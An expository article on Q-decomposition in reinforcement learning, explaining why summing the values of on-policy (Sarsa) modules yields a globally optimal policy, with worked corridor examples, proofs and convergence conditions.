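# Q-decomposition: when summing the values of on-policy modules gives the globally optimal policy

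## Modules, their rewards and the arbitrator that sums

Q-decomposition builds one reinforcement learning agent out of several smaller learners, called modules. A reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Each module has its own reward and estimates how much of that reward will follow from each available action. A central part, the arbitrator, adds up the estimates and takes the action with the highest total. Russell and Zimdars introduced the method in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* at the 2003 International Conference on Machine Learning. They claimed that it gives the best possible behaviour for the agent as a whole, provided that the modules learn in one particular way.

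The usual design has a single reward and a single learner, but many tasks have several sources of reward. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, an example used in *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022), a small pellet is worth 10 points and a moving banana can be worth 5,000. A designer could give each source its own module. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues, 2023) gives more practical reasons for dividing a task into subtasks, because it is hard to write one reward that produces the right behaviour in a complex task, and a designer can reuse solutions from earlier subtasks.

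### States, policies and action values

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that once the current state and action are known, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

A policy, written $\pi$, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly with some chance in it. What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, in which a reward $t$ steps away counts only $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The action value, or Q-value, is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on:

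$$Q_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right]$$

The subscript matters because an action's value depends on what the agent does afterwards. Most of the argument about Q-decomposition concerns which later behaviour a module's values are based on.

An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state. The greedy action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value, and an agent that always takes the greedy action according to the optimal policy's Q-values acts optimally.

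This section uses a small example from Murphy (2025), *Reinforcement Learning*. A vertical corridor has three cells, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, and an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down, and the episode ends when it leaves by either exit. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and all other rewards are 0. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts, so moving down from cell 3 has value 1 and every other move has value 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the optimal value of moving down is 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1. Moving up from cell 3 has value 0.81, because the agent then needs two more steps to reach the bottom exit. Moving down is the greedy action in every cell.

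### Sarsa and Q-learning

In that example the values follow from the layout by arithmetic. A learning agent does not know the layout. It keeps a table of estimates, usually all zero at first, and after every step it moves one entry some way towards a better-informed target. Suppose the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$, arrives in state $s'$ and there takes action $a'$. The two classic update rules are

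$$\text{Sarsa:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma\, Q(s',a')\,]$$

$$\text{Q-learning:}\quad Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s',b)\,]$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves. Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. Both rules use the table's estimate for the next state in place of future rewards, so information about rewards spreads from later states to earlier ones. In Murphy's run of Q-learning on the corridor, with $\eta = 1$, the entry for moving down from cell 3 is 1 after the first episode. The second episode sets the entry for cell 2 to 0.9, and the third sets the entry for cell 1 to 0.81.

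The rules differ only in the next action that goes into the target. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes next, while Q-learning uses the action with the highest value in the table, whatever the agent then does. Suppose the table already holds the optimal values, and the agent moves down from cell 2 to cell 3 and then, to explore, goes back up. For the first move, Sarsa's target is $0.9 \times 0.81 = 0.729$, which uses the value of going up from cell 3. Q-learning's target is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, which uses the value of the best action there.

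Sarsa is therefore an on-policy method, which means it learns the value of the policy the agent is following, including its exploratory steps. Q-learning is off-policy. According to the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, an off-policy learner can find the optimal policy even while acting at random, if it explores enough. The book's section *On-Policy Learning* adds that ignoring what the agent actually does can be dangerous when some actions carry large penalties, and that an on-policy learner accounts for the penalties of exploring.

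For a lone learner, the difference between the two rules disappears as exploration declines, because exploration is the only reason the next action would not be the greedy one. For a module inside a larger agent, the next action may also differ from the one the module values most because the arbitrator takes the other modules' values into account. Further training does not remove this second reason.

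### One cycle of Q-decomposition

Suppose there are $n$ modules. At every step module $j$ receives a component reward $r_j$, and the component rewards add up to the agent's total reward, $r = r_1 + \dots + r_n$. Module $j$ keeps a table of component values $Q_j(s,a)$, its estimates of the discounted component reward that will follow an action. No part of the agent needs to learn a table for the total reward, because, as Rietz and colleagues describe the design, the arbitrator obtains that by addition:

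$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} Q_j(s,a)$$

One cycle begins just after the agent has taken action $a$ in state $s$, and runs as follows.

1. The environment moves to state $s'$, and each module receives its own component reward $r_j$.
2. Each module reports its component value $Q_j(s',b)$ for every available action $b$.
3. The arbitrator adds the reports action by action. It picks the action with the highest summed value, or now and then a different one in order to explore. Call its choice $a'$.
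4. Each module updates its own table by Sarsa, with its own reward and the arbitrator's choice: $Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_j(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a')\,]$.
5. The agent carries out $a'$, and the cycle starts again.

The joint policy is the rule the arbitrator actually uses to choose actions, including exploratory ones. Every module learns values for this policy, although no single module determines it.

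Suppose the earlier corridor also has a reward of 0.6 at the top exit, which goes to module 2, while module 1 keeps the reward of 1 at the bottom. The best plan for the total is still to go down from every cell, because even from cell 1 the distant reward of 1 is worth 0.81 and the nearby one only 0.6. The table gives the component values after learning has settled on that plan and exploration has stopped.

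| Cell | Action | Module 1 | Module 2 | Summed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | down | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | up | 0.729 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2 | down | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | up | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 3 | down | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Module 2's value for moving up from cell 2 is 0, even though the move brings the agent right next to the exit that rewards module 2. The agent arrives in cell 1, and neither module receives a reward for the move. The summed values in cell 1 are 0.6 for up and 0.81 for down, so the arbitrator picks down. Module 2's value for down is 0 there, so its target is $0.9 \times 0 = 0$. Under Q-learning, module 2 would have used its own best action in cell 1, which is up, and its target would have been $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$. The agent will never collect that 0.54, because the arbitrator always picks down in cell 1.

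### The claim of 2003

Russell and Zimdars (2003) state in their abstract that if each module, which they call a "subagent", runs Sarsa to learn its local Q-function, then "a globally optimal policy is achieved". A globally optimal policy has the highest expected return for the total reward, so a single learner given the full reward could not find a better one. The proof uses the fact that the modules' separate Sarsa updates add up to one ordinary Sarsa update of the summed value.

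The abstract adds in parentheses that "local Q-learning leads to globally suboptimal behavior". In this variant, every module updates towards the next action that is best for itself. In the two-reward corridor, this makes the agent shuttle between cells 2 and 3 forever and collect nothing. Fatemi and Tavakoli report that Russell and Zimdars showed the suboptimality with a counterexample. The 2003 paper also named the fault the "illusion of control", a term Rietz and colleagues still use. It occurs when a module's values assume that the module itself will pick all the later actions.

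This part of the claim is easy to overlook. *Decomposition Methods with Deep Corrections for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) credits Russell and Zimdars with the idea of splitting a reward into additive terms, but describes a procedure in which a separate learner optimises each term and a fusion function combines the results. The paper correctly adds that this combination is not guaranteed to be optimal. But the 2003 abstract advises against learning each term in isolation, so a failure of the 2018 procedure is not evidence against the on-policy one.

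The abstract also contrasts Q-decomposition with designs in which the modules only recommend actions. A recommendation leaves out how much better a module's preferred action is than the alternatives, so the arbitrator can miss the action with the highest total value. Suppose one module values left, right and straight on at 10, 0 and 8, and another values them at 0, 10 and 8. The first recommends left and the second recommends right. An arbitrator that must follow one of these recommendations gets a total of 10, although straight on, the second choice of both modules, has a total of 16. An arbitrator that receives all the values can add them and choose straight on.

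Another advantage, according to Russell and Zimdars, is that a module can sometimes use far fewer states and actions than the whole agent needs. For example, if a state consists of three features with ten possible values each, a single learner has to learn about 1,000 states, but a module might need only ten if its reward depends on one feature that changes independently of the other two. Russell and Zimdars illustrated their results in two domains where the agent has to coordinate several behaviours.

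Later accounts differ slightly on the update rule. The abstract specifies plain Sarsa, and Rietz and colleagues likewise describe on-policy updates under the arbitrator's policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli describe a "Sarsa-like" update towards the action that maximises the arbitrator's value, called here the arbitrator-greedy update. The two rules differ only when the arbitrator explores by taking an action that does not have the highest sum. Sarsa then uses the action taken, while the arbitrator-greedy update uses the one with the highest sum. This difference is small compared with the gap between either rule and local Q-learning, but it affects what one has to prove about learning while the agent still explores.

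Sprague and Ballard (2003) presented a closely related algorithm, GM-Sarsa(0), in *Multiple-Goal Reinforcement Learning with Modular Sarsa(0)*, at a different conference in the same year as Russell and Zimdars. They treat each sub-goal as a separate Markov decision process and require the processes to share actions. Much like Russell and Zimdars, they criticize earlier methods for finding the best policy for each sub-goal and then merging the results, because policies that do well apart "may or may not perform well" together. They therefore look for policies in the context of the whole task. In their abstract, they claim approximate solutions and good policies, whereas Russell and Zimdars claim a globally optimal policy in theirs. This difference arises from how much of the state each module sees.

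If all modules share a discount factor $\gamma$, as in the cycle above, the stronger claim needs three assumptions. The component rewards must add up to the total reward at every step. Each module must receive the full state, meaning everything that affects what the environment does next, unless part of the state is enough for that module's values in the given task. Finally, the arbitrator must send the modules the action it chose, $a'$, because they need it for the Sarsa update.

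## The proof that summed module values give the optimal policy

The proof assumes that learning is over and that each table entry is exactly the component reward a module can expect under the joint policy. It does not show that learning reaches this point. Given exact values, two facts together show that the joint policy is globally optimal. First, the component values under one fixed policy add up to the value of the total reward. Second, when this policy always takes the action with the highest sum, the sums satisfy an equation whose only solution is the optimal values.

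### Component values add up under any fixed policy

For any joint policy $\pi$, let $Q_{j,\pi}(s,a)$ be module $j$'s exact component value when the agent follows $\pi$. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2021), in *Locality Matters*, call this a partial Q-function and note that these sum to the ordinary Q-function. Every expectation below starts from state $s$ and action $a$.

$$\begin{aligned}
Q_\pi(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_t\Big] && (1)\\
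&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t \sum_{j} r_{j,t}\Big] && (2)\\
&= \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{j}\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_{j,t}\Big] && (3)\\
&= \sum_{j}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t r_{j,t}\Big] && (4)\\
&= \sum_{j} Q_{j,\pi}(s,a) && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

Line 1 is the definition of an action value. Line 2 replaces the total reward with the sum of the component rewards, which is valid only if they add up to the total at every step.

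Line 3 changes the order of the two sums, which is valid because there are finitely many modules, the rewards are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1, so every sum is finite. The modules must also share a discount factor, so that the same $\gamma^t$ multiplies every module's reward at step $t$. With a different factor for each module, the inner sums would not be parts of one return.

Line 4 uses the linearity of expectation: the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds even if the component rewards depend on each other, for example if one event always rewards module 1 and penalises module 2. But all the averages must use the same possible futures with the same probabilities. The policy and the transition probabilities together determine these probabilities (Grand-Clément, 2026, *Robust Markov Decision Processes*), so the modules must share both. If module 1 computes its values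 for a policy that always goes down and module 2 for one that always goes up, the sum of their values is not the value of any policy.

Line 5 needs the full state because each expectation starts from $s$ and the joint policy chooses later actions based on each full later state. A module that observes only part of $s$ has to average over all the full states that share that part, and this average may differ from its value in $s$.

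The proof also works when the rewards are weighted. If the total reward is $\sum_j w_j r_j$, its action value under $\pi$ is $\sum_j w_j Q_{j,\pi}$. The weights can be negative. For example, Fatemi and Tavakoli describe a method that puts gains in one channel and the sizes of losses in another, then subtracts the second value from the first.

The corridor with two rewards shows that additivity does not depend on the policy being good. Suppose the agent goes up from every cell, which is a poor policy because it gives up the reward of 1 at the bottom. Moving up from cell 3 leads to the top exit two steps later, so module 2's value is $0.81 \times 0.6 = 0.486$ and module 1's is 0. The sum, 0.486, is exactly the policy's return. Moving down would give a sum of 1, so the policy does not take the action with the highest sum in that cell.

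### The sums satisfy the Bellman optimality equation

To get from additivity to optimality, the joint policy has to be greedy for its own summed values. The test of optimality is the Bellman optimality equation:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\,\big]$$

In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the sums pass this test. They write $f(s)$ for the arbitrator's choice in state $s$, which is an action with the highest sum there. Every module evaluates this choice and not its own favourite:

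$$Q_j(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s', f(s'))\,\big]$$

Adding these equations over all modules, with $Q = \sum_j Q_j$, gives

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[r + \gamma \sum_j Q_j(s', f(s'))\Big] && (6)\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s', f(s'))\big] && (7)\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma\, Q(s', \arg\max_b Q(s',b))\big] && (8)\\
&= \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)\big] && (9)
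\end{aligned}$$

Line 6 again requires additive rewards, a shared discount factor and shared transition probabilities. Line 7 holds because every module's equation uses the same action $f(s')$, so the component values add up to the summed value of that action. This step also requires every module to see the full state. As Laroche and colleagues point out, a module that sees only part of the state has to predict the arbitrator's choice. Two modules could then predict different actions, and the terms in the sum would belong to different actions.

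Line 8 writes out the arbitrator's rule. Line 9 says only that the value of a highest-valued action is the highest value.

The equation has only one solution. Suppose two tables $Q$ and $Q'$ both satisfy it, and let $D$ be the largest difference between matching entries. Then the two maxima in any state also differ by at most $D$, so the right-hand sides of the equation differ by at most $\gamma D$. Since the right-hand sides equal the tables, $D \le \gamma D$, and because $\gamma$ is below 1, $D$ must be 0. The summed values and the optimal values both satisfy the equation, so they are equal.

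By additivity, $Q$ is the return the agent gets by following $f$. Since $Q$ also equals the optimal values, $f$ achieves the highest possible return.

Laroche and colleagues start from module values that satisfy their equations but don't show that such values exist. Their existence follows from additivity and a standard theorem, recalled by Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, that some optimal policy always picks the same action in a given state. The component values of that policy add up to the optimal values, and the policy is greedy with respect to that sum, so the component values satisfy all the equations at once.

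According to the 2017 theorem, the method "converges to the global optimal policy", but the proof shows only that the agent is optimal once the module values satisfy their equations. It contains no argument that step-by-step updates lead to values that satisfy them.

In the corridor, the summed values satisfy the equation under the policy of always going down. For example, the summed value of moving up from cell 2 is 0.729, which equals 0.9 times the best sum in cell 1, 0.81. The other five entries also satisfy it. The equation fails under the policy of always going up. There, the summed value of moving down from cell 2 is $0.9 \times 0.486 = 0.4374$, but the equation requires $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, because the best action in cell 3 has a sum of 1.

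### Why the maximum comes after the sum

Local Q-learning fails this proof at one point. Each module puts its own best next action into its equation, so the sum contains $\sum_j \max_b Q_j(s',b)$ where the Bellman optimality equation has $\max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b)$. In general

$$\max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b) \;\le\; \sum_j \max_b Q_j(s',b)$$

because no single action can give a module more than that module's own maximum. The two sides are equal only if some action is the best one for every module at once. For the two modules that value left, right and straight on at 10, 0, 8 and at 0, 10, 8, the left side is 16 and the right side is 20. The agent would have to go left and right at the same time to get 20.

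Laroche and colleagues conclude that local Q-learning overestimates states in which the modules disagree. The summed values then satisfy an inequality instead of the Bellman optimality equation, so the uniqueness argument doesn't apply to them. An overestimate is harmless if it raises the values of all actions equally, but it changes behaviour when it favours some actions over others, as it does in the corridor.

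In some settings, the maximum of the sum equals the sum of the maxima. Zohar and colleagues call this the Q-Summation Maximization condition in their study of teams in which each agent controls its own part of a joint action. It holds, for instance, when no agent affects any other agent's state or reward, since all the agents can then take their own best actions at once. The modules in Q-decomposition share one action, so it can maximize every module's value only when the same action is best for all of them.

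### What "globally optimal" means for the modules

The proof covers every start state. Grand-Clément distinguishes an optimal policy, which is best for a given distribution of start states, from a uniformly optimal one, which is best for every distribution. If the agent in the corridor always starts in cell 3, a policy that goes down from cell 3 and up from cell 1 is optimal only in the weaker sense, because the agent never visits cell 1. The summed values rule this policy out. Policies that randomize or depend on the past also earn no more in expectation than the arbitrator, which uses only the current state.

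The policy is optimal for the total reward, but no module is guaranteed the best value for its own reward. In the corridor, module 2 collects no reward under the globally optimal policy, although it could collect its reward from any cell if it controlled the agent. An arbitrator that ensured module 2 got some reward would lower the total.

The best plan therefore depends on the relative size of the component rewards. Doubling both rewards in the corridor doubles all the sums and leaves the best plan unchanged. Raising only the top reward, from 0.6 to 0.9, changes the plan in cell 1, where going up is now worth 0.9 and going down is still worth 0.81. Rietz and colleagues point out that a subtask the designer considers minor can outweigh an important one if its rewards are large enough. Their method transforms the subtasks before adding them up. The proof takes the component rewards as given,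 so it doesn't show whether their sizes are right.

Sources disagree about what a component value means. Fatemi and Tavakoli write that a channel's value doesn't solve a Bellman equation of its own and has no meaning, such as an expected return, until the arbitrator adds it to the others. That seems too strong once the values have converged. Each component value then satisfies the Bellman equation for the arbitrator's policy, though not the *optimality* equation for its own reward, so it is the return the agent can expect from that component under the arbitrator's policy. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues interpret it this way in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, and use it to explain an agent's choices by comparing two actions one reward type at a time.

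### Ties leave the sum unique but not its parts

This reading needs some care when two actions have the same summed value. The uniqueness argument applies to the sums, but the component values also depend on which optimal policy the arbitrator follows, and a tie allows more than one.

Suppose a path leads to a fork. Going left ends the episode with a reward of 1 for module 1, and going right ends it with a reward of 1 for module 2. Both actions have a summed value of 1. The modules' values at the fork are $(1,0)$ if the arbitrator goes left and $(0,1)$ if it goes right. One step earlier, with $\gamma = 0.9$, the values of walking to the fork are $(0.9,0)$ if the arbitrator will go left, $(0,0.9)$ if it will go right, and $(0.45,0.45)$ if it will choose by a fair coin toss. The sum is 0.9 in all three cases.

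All modules must assume the same choice at the fork. If module 1 assumes left and module 2 assumes right, their values one step earlier are $(0.9,0.9)$, which sum to 1.8, twice what the agent can get. The arbitrator would then choose to walk to the fork over a guaranteed reward of 1.5 elsewhere. The agent can therefore act suboptimally even though each module assumes an optimal action at the fork. Line 7 of the proof rules this out by using the same $f(s')$ in every module's equation.

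Ties do not harm the agent's behaviour as long as the modules agree and the arbitrator uses a plain or weighted sum. *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where ties do harm under a nonlinear utility. There are three objectives, and the utility is twice the first value minus the product of the other two. Two tied actions lead to $(7,-1,-5)$ and $(7,-5,-1)$, each with a utility of 9. An agent that breaks the tie at random learns the average, $(7,-3,-3)$, for the earlier action that leads to this choice, and this average has a utility of only 5. The agent therefore prefers an alternative worth $(8,-3,-3)$, which has a utility of 7, and misses the 9. With a plain sum, the two tied outcomes and their average are all worth 1. Vamplew and colleagues note that ties are harmless for any linear utility, since every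 mixture of two tied outcomes has the same utility as the outcomes themselves.

A tie does matter for the explanations that Juozapaitis and colleagues want to give. A user of their method who wanted to know why the agent walks to the fork would see module 1's goal as the whole reason under one optimal policy and module 2's goal as the whole reason under another.

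## When the learning process reaches the optimum

The optimality proof assumes exact component values, but a learning agent usually starts with tables of zeros. The arbitrator therefore acts on sums of wrong entries, and every module learns values for a policy that changes as the sums change. Sarsa modules can still learn the optimal policy. Under the right conditions, the sum of their tables changes exactly as the table of a single Sarsa learner would, so a convergence theorem for the single learner also applies to the sum.

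### Several Sarsa tables behave like one

Suppose every module has a table over the full state, and all modules share the discount factor $\gamma$ and the learning rate $\eta$, also called the step size. Adding up their Sarsa updates gives

$$\sum_j Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\sum_j Q_j(s,a) + \eta\Big[\sum_j r_j + \gamma \sum_j Q_j(s',a')\Big]$$

The square bracket contains the total reward and the summed value of the next action, so this is the ordinary Sarsa update applied to the summed table.

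For example, suppose two modules' estimates are 2 and −1 for the action just taken and 3 and −2 for the next action, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\gamma = 0.9$, module 1's target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$ and module 2's is $0 - 0.9 \times 2 = -1.8$. With $\eta = 0.5$, each estimate moves halfway to its target, to 2.85 and −1.4, so the sum moves from 1 to 1.45. A single learner that starts with the summed estimates, 1 for each action, and receives the total reward of 1 has a target of $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$, so its estimate for the action just taken also moves from 1 to 1.45.

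The two agents also choose the same actions, because the arbitrator's choice depends only on the sums of the modules' tables. Suppose the summed table and the single learner's table start out equal, and both agents use the same random numbers to explore and break ties. They then take the same action. If chance events in the environment also turn out the same way for both, they receive the same total reward and reach the same next state, and their tables are still equal after the update. The same argument applies to every later step. If the agents don't share random numbers, individual runs can differ, but every possible run has the same probability for both.

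Under these conditions, Q-decomposition therefore learns at the same speed as ordinary Sarsa. It can learn faster only if the conditions don't hold, for example if the modules have smaller tables.

The learning rate may vary over time and between table entries, as long as all modules use the same rate for the same update. A common choice is $\eta = 1/n$ for the $n$th update of an entry. With this choice, full-state modules automatically use the same rate, since they always update the same entry at the same time.

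### Conditions for Sarsa to converge

Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved that a single Sarsa learner's values converge to the optimal values, and its policy to an optimal policy, with probability 1 (*Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, 2000). Because of the match above, the same holds for the summed table and the arbitrator's policy. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a separate table entry for each state-action pair, and rewards with finite variance. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake can permanently cut it off from part of the task. An episodic task such as the corridor doesn't strictly meet this last assumption, because the agent can't leave an exit, but new episodes serve the same purpose if they keep bringing the agent back to every cell.

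The remaining conditions concern the learning rates and exploration. For each entry, the learning rates must add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. The choice $\eta = 1/n$ satisfies both requirements because $1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots$ grows without limit, while $1 + \frac14 + \frac19 + \dots$ stays below 1.65. If the rates shrank too quickly, an entry could get stuck too close to its starting value. If they didn't shrink at all, random rewards would keep the entry fluctuating. A constant rate of 1 works in Murphy's run of the corridor only because nothing there is random.

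The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state that it visits infinitely often, and its probability of choosing a greedy action must approach 1. Singh and colleagues call such a policy "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration", or GLIE.

The corridor with rewards of 1 at the bottom and 0.6 at the top shows why the arbitrator has to explore. Suppose the agent always starts in cell 1 and happens to go up in the first episode. The summed value of going up becomes positive, while the value of going down is still 0. An arbitrator that never explores will go up in every later episode, and the modules will never learn that going down is worth 0.81.

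One schedule that meets both requirements is to explore with probability $c/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state, where $c$ is between 0 and 1. These probabilities add up to infinity, which Singh and colleagues show is enough to guarantee that the agent tries each action infinitely often. With $c/n^2$ they would add up to a finite number, and the agent might never try some action again. Because $n$ counts visits to each state separately, the agent still explores a lot in states it rarely reaches.

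The guarantee gives little indication of how quickly learning reaches the optimum. With $c = 0.5$, the agent makes on average fewer than four exploratory choices in the first 1,000 visits to a state and about seven in the first million. Some of these choices still select the greedy action, because the agent explores by picking at random among all actions.

The theorem also allows Boltzmann exploration, where an action's probability is proportional to $e^{\beta Q(s,a)}$ and $\beta$ grows with the logarithm of the number of visits. To meet the conditions, the growth rate must account for the gaps between the actions' values. In Q-decomposition, these values are sums over the modules, so the arbitrator can set the schedule without knowing each module's contribution.

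To see why exploration has to fade, compare Sarsa's target with that of Q-learning:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s',a') = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b) + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \max_b Q(s',b)\big]$$

The last term is the value lost by not taking the greedy action next, and it is 0 when the agent takes that action. In the earlier example of going back up from cell 3, it is $0.729 - 0.9 = -0.171$. If that happens 10% of the time, the average loss is about 0.017. This average goes to 0 as exploration fades, provided the table entries stay bounded. Singh and colleagues prove that they stay bounded by showing that Sarsa's entries always lie between those of two Q-learning processes that make the same updates, one using the best next action and the other the worst.

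The remaining process is Q-learning with a disturbance that dies out. Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993) had already rigorously proved that Q-learning converges, in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, and the 2000 proof extends their argument to allow for the disturbance. But with local Q-learning modules, the summed target differs from the Q-learning target for the total reward by $\gamma\big[\sum_j \max_b Q_j(s',b) - \max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b)\big]$, which doesn't depend on exploration and so doesn't fade as exploration does.

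The theorem covers only one-step updates. Singh and colleagues write that their results don't seem to extend naturally to multi-step versions of Sarsa, which use several later rewards at once. The modules still match a single learner in these versions, because multi-step updates also add up, but the 2000 paper gives no convergence theorem for this case.

### What modules learn if exploration never fades

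Designers often leave exploration at a fixed level, for example so that the agent can adapt if the task changes. Singh and colleagues proved a separate result for this case, covering rules that rank the actions by value and give each rank a fixed probability, with higher ranks at least as likely as lower ones. One such rule is $\varepsilon$-greedy exploration, which picks a random action with probability $\varepsilon$ and the greedy action otherwise. The result doesn't cover Boltzmann exploration with a fixed $\beta$, whose probabilities depend on the sizes of the values as well as their order.

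Under such a rule, if every rank has a positive probability, Sarsa converges to the best policy among those that explore in the prescribed way. Q-decomposition ranks actions by their summed values, so the modules together find the best policy for an arbitrator that must keep exploring. This policy may differ from the best one without exploration. In a three-state example by Singh and colleagues, with a discount factor of 0.9, the better action in one state is worth 75.8 without exploration and the other 74.9. If the agent explores half the time, the first action becomes the worse one, at 58.6 against 58.8, because it leads to a state where a random choice can reduce the return.

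The corridor behaves similarly if the top reward is 0.75. Without exploration, going down from cell 1 is worth 0.81 and is still the best plan. If the arbitrator chooses at random 40% of the time, the value of going down falls to about 0.735, because the bottom exit is three moves away and exploration can interrupt the trip. Going up ends the episode at once and is still worth 0.75, so Sarsa modules settle on going up from cell 1. This is the right choice while exploration continues, because the agent's average return from cell 1 is 0.747, compared with 0.736 if its greedy action there were down. But if the designer switches exploration off after training, the agent collects 0.75 instead of the 0.81 it could have had.

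Juozapaitis and colleagues call the outcome of on-policy learning with fixed exploration an "ε-optimal" policy. Singh and colleagues identify it more exactly as the best policy with that amount of exploration. The 2003 claim that Sarsa modules reach a globally optimal policy therefore holds in the ordinary sense only if exploration fades.

Fixed exploration also changes the component values. In the corridor with a top reward of 0.6 and 20% exploration, module 1's value for going down from cell 1 is 0.768 instead of 0.81. Module 2's is about 0.006 instead of 0, because the agent sometimes turns round and leaves by the top exit. These values are correct for the exploring agent, but Juozapaitis and colleagues object that they don't describe the greedy agent a designer would deploy. They also think exploring less doesn't help, because their explanations compare the chosen action with its alternatives,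 and the modules need enough exploration to learn the values of those alternatives.

### Updating towards the arbitrator's greedy action

Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore use the arbitrator-greedy update, which they adapted from an algorithm for teams of agents whose convergence had not been settled. Its target uses the greedy action $a^+$ even when the agent explores:

$$Q_j(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q_j(s,a) + \eta\,[\,r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(s',a^+)\,], \qquad a^+ = \arg\max_b \sum_k Q_k(s',b)$$

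Adding up these updates gives $\gamma \max_b \sum_j Q_j(s',b)$ in the target, which is Q-learning for the total reward. The summed table therefore converges to the optimal values under the standard conditions for Q-learning. Learning rates must shrink and every entry must be updated infinitely often, but exploration doesn't have to fade. In the corridor with a top reward of 0.75, the modules would learn the value 0.81 for going down from cell 1 even if the arbitrator explored 40% of the time. The agent would then act optimally once the designer switched exploration off.

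This also supplies the convergence argument that Laroche and colleagues' 2017 proof lacks. Convergence does not guarantee an optimal policy, however. Laroche and colleagues recall a theorem that modules learning off-policy converge under any fixed arbitrator if each module's own environment is Markov and each learning method would converge for a single learner. Local Q-learning meets these conditions because no module's target depends on another module's table, but the policy it leads to can be suboptimal.

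### Why the component values are harder

The sum can converge even if its parts don't, since one component could drift upwards while another drifts downwards by the same amount. Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that under the arbitrator-greedy update, each component also converges to its correct value under the optimal policy.

The usual proof for Q-learning relies on a contraction. For any two tables, the largest difference between their expected targets is at most $\gamma$ times the largest difference between the tables, so repeated updates bring different starting tables together. The sums have this property, but the components do not, because a tiny change in one component can switch the arbitrator's choice and greatly change a module's target.

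Suppose that in the next state module 1 values left at 10.01 and right at 0, while module 2 values left at 0 and right at 10. Left has the higher sum, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and no immediate reward, module 1's target is 9.009. If module 1's value for left falls to 9.99, right has the higher sum and module 1's target drops to 0. A contraction with factor $\gamma$ would turn this change of 0.02 into a change of at most 0.018 in any target, but module 1's target changes by 9.009. The summed target changes only from 9.009 to 9, which is within the limit.

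Juozapaitis and colleagues get round the problem by showing that a contraction for the components exists after a finite number of updates, although none exists early in learning. This is possible because there is a gap in value between the best action and the next best. In the corridor with rewards of 1 and 0.6, the smallest gap in optimal summed values is 0.171, in cell 2. The sums converge whatever the components do, so from some point on every sum stays within 0.085 of its final value, which is less than half the gap. The remaining errors are then too small to reverse the order of the two actions, and the arbitrator's greedy choice is down in every cell. Each module is now learning the value of a fixed policy, which is a standard problem with a contraction. The number of updates this takes depends on the gap and on chance, so a designer can't use the theorem to tell when the component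 values have become reliable.

The same reasoning applies to Sarsa modules whose exploration fades over time. Once the summed values have settled which actions are greedy, the modules evaluate a policy that differs from the optimal one only in its remaining exploration.

If two actions tie for best, the gap is 0 and this argument fails. An example is the earlier path to a fork, where left rewards module 1 and right rewards module 2, but with each reward now 0 or 2 on a coin toss. The agent picks a direction at random on every visit, as the arbitrator-greedy update permits, and the learning rate is $1/n$. The estimates for left and right both approach the average reward of 1, but chance keeps changing which is higher.

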